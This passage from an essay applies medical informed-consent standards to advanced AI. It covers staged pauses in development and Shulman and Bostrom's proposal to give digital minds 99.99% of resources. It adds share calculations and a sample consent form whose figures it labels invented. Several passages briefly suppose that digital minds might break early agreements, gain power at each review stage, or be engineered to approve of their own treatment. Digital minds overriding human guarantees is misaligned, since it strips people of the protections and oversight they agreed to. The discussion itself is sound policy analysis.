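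Many voters therefore seem to prefer whichever restriction a pollster offers over doing nothing, but prefer safety standards to a ban when they can choose between them. This is good evidence that Americans have not agreed to a race, but weak evidence that they would refuse superintelligence under all conditions. None of these polls gave people anything like the information a surgeon must disclose. Developers who want permission have more work to do than people who want to withhold it, because ignorance undermines permission more than refusal.

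### Slowing the operation down

One of several ways to slow down without a permanent ban is for the leading developer to use some or all of its technical lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself once a competitor catches up, but he notes that any lead is now only a few months.

A government could instead impose a moratorium, or let developers proceed only after they had met safety standards. Bostrom thinks that standards might be better in theory, but that officials could struggle to define them precisely enough. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

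Governments could also apply safety standards in stages, requiring developers to meet them again before each large increase in their systems' abilities. Officials would then need to measure those abilities, and a poor measure might let a company stay at one stage while its systems became more dangerous.

Making the transition in stages would leave room for Bostrom's plan to pause late, when safety work is most productive. It would also resemble Brennan's proposal for human enhancement, in which people live with each moderate change before deciding on the next. Unlike a patient under anaesthetic, the public could watch the first stage and tell developers to stop.

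Whether the public could stop development depends on who judges the safeguards. Companies could agree among themselves that a system was safe enough for the next stage, and most voters could not tell from a technical test score what they were being asked to accept. For the pauses to help with consent, someone independent would have to explain what systems at the next stage could do, what had gone wrong at the present one and which changes would be irreversible. Governments would then need the power to halt development if voters rejected the next step.

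## The 99.99 per cent proposal: the standards applied to a division of resources

Bostrom's comparison with surgery covers only the launch of a superintelligence. If the superintelligence worked as intended, people would still have to decide who gets the wealth it creates. Digital minds, which his launch models leave out, might have a strong claim to it. Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already suggested a division in their paper on digital minds.

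### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources:

- Policy A gives 100% to humans.
- Policy B gives 100% to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

Someone who cares only about total well-being prefers B but should find C about 99.99% as good. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may also be more than 90% as desirable as A "from an ordinary human perspective", because digital minds would make the world so rich that 0.01% of its resources would be a fortune. They would therefore like to make C more likely and both extremes less likely. Nobody can be sure which moral view is right, and a compromise gives each side less reason to fight for everything. They think describing such a future is easier than stopping one side from trampling the other later.

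*Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a similar bargain that divides resources by location. Most people get the Milky Way and make it good by ordinary standards, while a small group of utilitarians gets every other galaxy within reach. Each side gets nearly everything it wants. Voters might find this easier to picture than a percentage, but they would know just as little about what happened in the other galaxies.

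### What 0.01% comes to

Under policy C, each of the eight billion people now alive would get 1.25 parts in 100 trillion of all resources. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman list three minimum levels for humans, ordered from what they think is the strongest case to the weakest: everybody should have access to a fantastically good life, everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, such as 10%.

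| Arrangement | Humanity's share | Each person's share, in quadrillionths |
|---|---|---|
| One quadrillionth each | 0.0008% | 1 |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 12.5 |
| Humanity controls 10% | 10% | 12,500 |

Policy C is therefore about 12 times as generous as the second minimum, but gives humans only a thousandth of the third.

Even the smallest of these shares could be enormous. The sun produces about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), and that sunlight carries roughly 9,000 times the energy humanity now uses. Even if the sun's output were the only resource to divide, policy C would give each person about a tenth of the energy the whole world uses today.

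But the same 0.01% share would be a disaster for humans if it took effect too early. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, and 0.01% of that is $1.50 per person a year. World output would have to grow 10,000-fold before that share gave humans as much as they have today. That would take about 310 years at 3% growth a year, or under seven years if the economy doubled every six months.

Each person's share also depends on the number of people. It would fall below a quadrillionth if there were more than 100 billion humans, which is conceivable if people stop dying of old age and keep having children. A woman who moved her mind onto a computer and made a million copies of it might claim a million human shares. Bostrom and Shulman also think past generations should get some consideration, perhaps more than 1% of humanity's allocation, for example by having their wishes carried out.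 A proposal would have to specify who counts as human before anyone could work out her share of the 0.01%.

### Whether C is 90% as good for humans

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, the forum post that also questioned the definition of super-beneficiaries, objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain where the 90% comes from. Presumably they rely on diminishing returns, since a second house improves a person's life less than the first. But the post points out that Bostrom was more sceptical about this in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, where he suggested that people might invent new ways to live extremely well that need a lot of resources. Extra resources would then keep making a large difference. Both papers are tentative, so they do not flatly contradict each other.

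The figure depends heavily on how fast the returns diminish. The table below shows the value of C as a percentage of the value of A under three invented assumptions. With linear preferences, twice the resources are twice as good. With logarithmic preferences, every tenfold increase adds the same amount of value, counting from today's average standard of living. With satiable preferences, value approaches a ceiling, and a person with 100 times today's average resources is halfway to it.

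| Preferences | Total is a million times today's | Total is ten trillion times today's |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Logarithmic | 33% | 69% |
| Satiable | 50% | Over 99.99% |

The second column of figures corresponds roughly to the sun's whole output. For C to reach 90% with logarithmic preferences, the total would have to be 10⁴⁰ times today's, which would take more suns than astronomers think exist in the observable universe. Someone with these preferences would do much better to ask for Bostrom and Shulman's 10%. If the total were ten trillion times today's, 10% would be 92% as good for her as humans keeping everything, and a utilitarian would still get about 90% of what he wanted.

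Most of what people want now, such as food, health and company, is satiable, which favours the 90% claim. But *Convergence and Compromise* gives examples of selfish wants that are not. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want a bigger monument than a rival's. Billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn them, which is weak evidence that people keep finding uses for money. Forethought also points out that the timing of a bargain can change its result. People who are still fairly poor may get most of what they want from a modest share, but once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be insatiable. If so, people who accepted C today might sincerely think it nearly perfect and later feel that they had accepted too little.

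Linear preferences don't always count against C. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the existence of happy, flourishing people. By pooling their resources they get a million times as many flourishing people, so each is a thousand times better off by her own standards. The same reasoning applies to policy C. Suppose a woman's preferences are linear, and she values resources she controls a thousand times as much as resources that support flourishing digital minds. Under policy A she controls one eight-billionth of everything, so C is about eight million times better for her. Few people seem to care about strangers without limit as their numbers grow, but for those who do, C would not be a sacrifice.

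All these figures depend on people being able to say how much they would value each outcome. Paul's argument implies that they can't, and nobody has lived under A or C who could tell them. The "ordinary human perspective" on C is two philosophers' forecast of what people would think of it, and the philosophers have not seen C themselves.

However, a person may not need the exact figure. She can judge that C, with a good guaranteed income, would be better than the life she has now. She needs the comparison with A only to decide whether to hold out for more, and that decision also depends on what would happen if she refused. Suppose refusal would lead to A with probability p and otherwise to B. If she rates B at zero and C at 69% of A, she should accept C whenever p is below 69%. Nobody has a good estimate of p, and it could easily matter more than whether C is worth 69% or 90% of A.

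### A consent form for policy C

The consent form below follows the disclosure rules in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery*, but its guarantees and dates are invented. Shulman and Bostrom do not draft a consent form.

1. This proposal gives digital minds 99.99% of all the resources that anyone can reach from Earth. Humans keep 0.01%, in equal shares that nobody may buy or sell.
2. Whatever your share is worth, you will have at least $100,000 a year at today's prices, a home, medical care and protection from violence. Digital minds get nothing until everyone has this.
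3. Experts disagree about what the digital minds' lives will be like. Some expect those lives to be bad.
4. Nobody can tell you what you might have done with a larger share, or what living among so many digital minds will be like.
5. Living among them may change what you care about. Some of the proposal's supporters will gain if you come to care less about your share.
6. The chance that humans will lose these guarantees within a century is between … and … per cent.
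7. The alternatives include a human share of 10%, a delay of 20 years, and a ban on creating super-beneficiaries.
8. If most people vote no, nobody may create super-beneficiaries for 20 years.
9. Once digital minds depend on a resource to live, humans cannot take it back without harming them.
10. A list overleaf names everyone who drafted this proposal or advised on it, including AI systems, and what each of them stands to gain.

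Items 1 and 2 would conflict for a long time. The guaranteed income would cost $800 trillion a year, nearly seven times present world output, and 0.01% would not cover it until output had grown about 67,000-fold. Until then humans would need more than 0.01%, so the form should state which item takes priority. It should probably be the guarantee, because that is the part people can judge.

### Which terms people could grasp

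Most adults could understand a guaranteed income, a home and medical care, because they already know what it is like to have or lack them. They could also understand protection from violence, although they would have to trust that it would be enforced. They could understand that the change may be permanent at least as well as they understand that an amputation is permanent.

The size of the share is harder to understand. People might be able to repeat that they would get 12.5 quadrillionths of everything without knowing whether that was a good deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes how, in the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a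 small group of insiders became extremely rich. A ban on selling shares would prevent this from happening between humans, but it would not help if humanity as a whole had undervalued the 99.99%.

Item 3 covers the part of the proposal that even specialists understand least. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. Respondents estimated what share of digital minds' total welfare would come from super-beneficiaries ten years after the first digital mind was created, assuming that happened by 2040. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was zero.

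Many of the experts doubted that anyone could build such a mind within ten years, or would have a commercial reason to when smaller systems were cheaper and easier to manage. Some thought that greater intelligence might not bring a proportional increase in the capacity for welfare, and some questioned whether it makes sense to speak of a thousand times a human's welfare. Others saw no reason for that capacity to stop near the human level. They noted that faster hardware could fit more experience into each year, and that utilitarians might build super-beneficiaries on purpose. They also thought that even a few of them might account for nearly all welfare.

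These answers weaken the case for policy C less than they seem to. Caviola and Saad defined a super-beneficiary as a mind with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Shulman and Bostrom define one by how efficiently it turns resources into well-being, so a digital mind no happier than a human would qualify if it needed a thousandth of the resources to run. The survey also asked about a single decade, while Shulman and Bostrom are writing about the long run. Even so, the experts' median forecast was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans.

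A more serious problem for item 3 is that about 20% of the experts who answered expected digital minds' welfare to be negative overall in the first decade. If digital minds' lives were bad, policy C would spend nearly all resources on lives of suffering, and a utilitarian would have more reason than anyone to oppose it. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. The survey is still better evidence than most voters would have, and it supports telling them only that nobody knows whether digital minds' welfare would be positive or negative.

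The philosopher William MacAskill, who has worked on these questions for years, told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

Item 6 is incomplete because nobody can fill in the numbers. Under Dougherty's standard, people must know roughly how likely a bad outcome is and how bad it would be, so the blanks may by themselves invalidate consent. Millum and Bromwich would accept the form if the people who wrote it had no estimate and said so. Either way, the blanks are a reason to delay any part of the proposal that increases the risk nobody can estimate.

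Testing a sample of voters before the vote would be safer than letting only people who understand the form decide. If too many misunderstood it, the form could be rewritten or the vote postponed. Forethought considers a rigorous test for anyone who wants to make an early deal about future resources, ideally one that screens for good judgement as well as knowledge. Such a test might work for private deals, but policy C would bind everyone, including those who failed. Many people could fail, since about half of trial participants do not understand randomisation.

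### Whether people could refuse

Humans now control nearly all the resources to be divided. If they rejected policy C before anyone had created super-beneficiaries, they would give up some future wealth and keep what they have. If they waited until digital minds ran most of the economy, a refusal might achieve nothing. But people know least about the choice now, when they are best able to refuse it. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* describes the same tension for agreements in general. The prospect of radical change gives people a reason to make an agreement in advance, but also makes it hard for them to know what the change will bring.

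Forethought's 2026 paper argues that some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so it values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each would give both sides 50 times that amount. Once one side knows it will win, it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

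Humans might gain in the same way by settling their share before they know how powerful digital minds will be. However, digital minds could not sign the agreement before they existed, and might not feel bound by it later. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. An early agreement would protect humans only if it could be enforced without relying on good faith.

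Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* accepts that compromises necessarily reflect power, so the more powerful get more of what they want. That is probably true of any lasting bargain, but consent has to meet a further condition, which the agreement at Bikini probably did not meet. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* draws a useful distinction between trades and threats. In its example of a threat, Alice does not care about animals but knows that Bob does, and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whatever Bob chooses, he will probably think the world worse than it would have been without Alice.

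Suppose a company tells voters that it will create super-beneficiaries whatever they decide, and that without an agreement humans will probably end up with nothing. Voting for C would then be sensible, but voters would be giving in to a threat, because people would have been safer if the company had never existed. The promise in item 8 makes the vote a real choice, but it would be worth very little unless governments could detect and stop anyone who tried to build super-beneficiaries after a no vote.

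### Permanence and the right to withdraw

A participant can leave a clinical trial, and a biobank donor can usually have her sample destroyed or kept out of future research. But no individual could withdraw from policy C on her own, because she would still live in the world it had created. Humans could collectively vote to end the policy, but by then trillions of digital minds might depend on the resources, and taking everything back would kill them.

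Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many specific permanent choices early, particularly changes that could mistakenly remove people's will to reverse them. They want the long-term future to depend on careful reflection instead. They also call for stronger standards of informed consent to protect against technologies that alter people's minds, but do not specify those standards. Policy C would not alter anyone's mind directly, but living under it might, so the same caution seems appropriate. Adopting C permanently would be the kind of early choice that Bostrom and Shulman advise against.

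But some permanence would protect humans. Bostrom and Shulman point out that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might keep happening at their historical rate, measured in the time that digital minds experience. If those minds lived a thousand times as fast as humans and had one upheaval every hundred years of their time, humans would face an upheaval about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year lifetime. A guarantee to humans would be nearly worthless if digital minds could reopen it whenever they liked.

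It therefore makes sense to treat the parts of the proposal differently. The human guarantee should be permanent, and so should the right of existing digital minds to enough resources to go on living. Permission to create more digital minds could expire, so that humans who regretted the agreement could stop the digital population from growing without killing anyone. They might also be able to take back some resources by running existing minds more slowly, since Shulman and Bostrom note that a faster mind needs more hardware. A mind running at half speed would have half as many experiences each calendar year, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than death.

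The agreement could also allow for honest mistakes. Courts already cancel some contracts because of duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, and Forethought suggests allowing early deals about future resources to be cancelled on broader grounds. Someone would have to distinguish people who had reasoned badly, given what anyone could have known at the time, from people who merely disliked the result. Forethought suggests AI could help judges with this, but in a dispute over policy C, a digital judge would have a stake in the ruling.

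### Grants in stages

*How to Make the Future Better* recommends that new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, especially on questions that nobody yet has the wisdom to decide well, such as the rights of AIs and the use of resources in space. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

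Digital minds could likewise receive resources in stages, with a vote before each one. The figures below are invented.

| Years | Most that digital minds may use | Compared with today's total, if the whole is ten trillion times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0.0001% | 10 million times |
| 21–40 | 0.01% | 1 billion times |
| 41–60 | 1% | 100 billion times |
| From 61 | 99.99% | About 10 trillion times |

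At least 99% of all resources would remain uncommitted for the first sixty years, but the first stage alone would give digital minds ten million times what humanity has now. Before deciding on the next stage, voters could see how those minds lived and whether the human guarantees had held. They could also start to fill in the missing numbers in item 6.

The delay would lose little value on the view that counts only total well-being. Bostrom and Shulman point out that this view values good things equally whenever and wherever they happen, so it would allow waiting for resources in distant galaxies. Some galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime as the universe expands, but sixty years is very short on that scale. Most resources lie in space, so governments could limit the early stages partly by restricting who may claim resources there.

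Deciding in stages also has drawbacks. Forethought's 2026 paper discusses time-limited agreements between great powers and gives the example of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. If one side has become much stronger by the time of the review, it can demand better terms. If both sides anticipate the review, they may race to be the stronger one. Digital minds would probably gain power at every stage, so humans who postponed everything might end up with less than if they had settled at the start.

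Humans and digital minds would also experience the length of a stage differently. Twenty years between votes is reasonable for humans, but a digital mind running a thousand times as fast would experience them as 20,000 years. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of years. That would suit digital minds better, but it might force humans to vote every week.

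A single final agreement protects the human share better, but stages let people learn more about what they are agreeing to. It is probably most sensible to fix the human guarantees at the start, when humans have the most bargaining power, and release resources to digital minds gradually. If people could not agree on a new stage, the old limits would stay in force, so the stronger side could not gain by refusing to negotiate. Each stage might still change the people who vote on the next, so it would help to judge every stage by criteria written before the first, or to consult a saved copy of an early digital voter.

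Forethought also suggests a cap on early deals, so that nobody could commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The proposal is meant for deals between humans, but it would work here too. Under such a cap, even a terrible mistake would leave humans with 90% of what they might have claimed, compared with 0.01% under the original Policy C.

### Digital minds that agree by design

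Digital minds would soon outnumber and outthink humans, so a division of resources will not last unless they respect it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. They ask whether there is something wrong with engineering minds "to ensure their consent".

They compare this with raising children. Hardly anyone objects when parents teach children to respect their elders, but many people would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to make the child obedient. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences with digital minds. Parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper wishes that conflict with the obedience, and suffer guilt or frustration, but designers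 might be able to give a digital mind a mild respect for human interests that caused no inner conflict.

Designers have to choose some preferences, so choosing is not wrong in itself, but this does not mean they may choose whatever suits them. For example, a company that has to give a mind some attitude to work could make it enjoy good work, or make it content to work for nothing. Designers would also have to check that the mind has no inner conflict, and the reports of a mind built to approve of its situation would be poor evidence.

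Bostrom and Shulman set a stricter standard for consent to work. They think that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. But they also think consent will not reliably protect AIs, even ones as intelligent as a human adult. Designers might have engineered the consent, or one unusually compliant mind might copy itself until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. Bostrom and Shulman would also avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created.

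If designers build a mind to approve of policy C, its approval cannot show that the policy is fair. Shulman and Bostrom's other test, whether people would accept the same rule for humans in a similar position, is more useful. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births or require parents to put up money for each child. Similar limits on copying digital minds therefore seem fair. If people could clone themselves before an election, the clones might have to share their creator's vote. The same rule would stop a company from gaining votes by producing a billion supporters of policy C just before the count.

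The guaranteed human income passes this test fairly well. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few people consider this unfair to everyone else. Humans will probably cost more to keep alive than digital minds, so a larger payment to each human need not be discrimination. This argument supports giving humans enough for a decent life, but not a tenth of the universe.

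Designers could still make digital minds like the arrangement, because this would make the agreement more stable and might make the minds happier. But they would have to justify the arrangement on grounds other than the minds' approval. The same applies to human voters, since Bostrom and Shulman expect technology to eventually allow fairly precise control over human motives too. If a government used such technology to make people content with 0.01%, their votes for policy C would be no better as evidence than the approval of a mind designed to approve.
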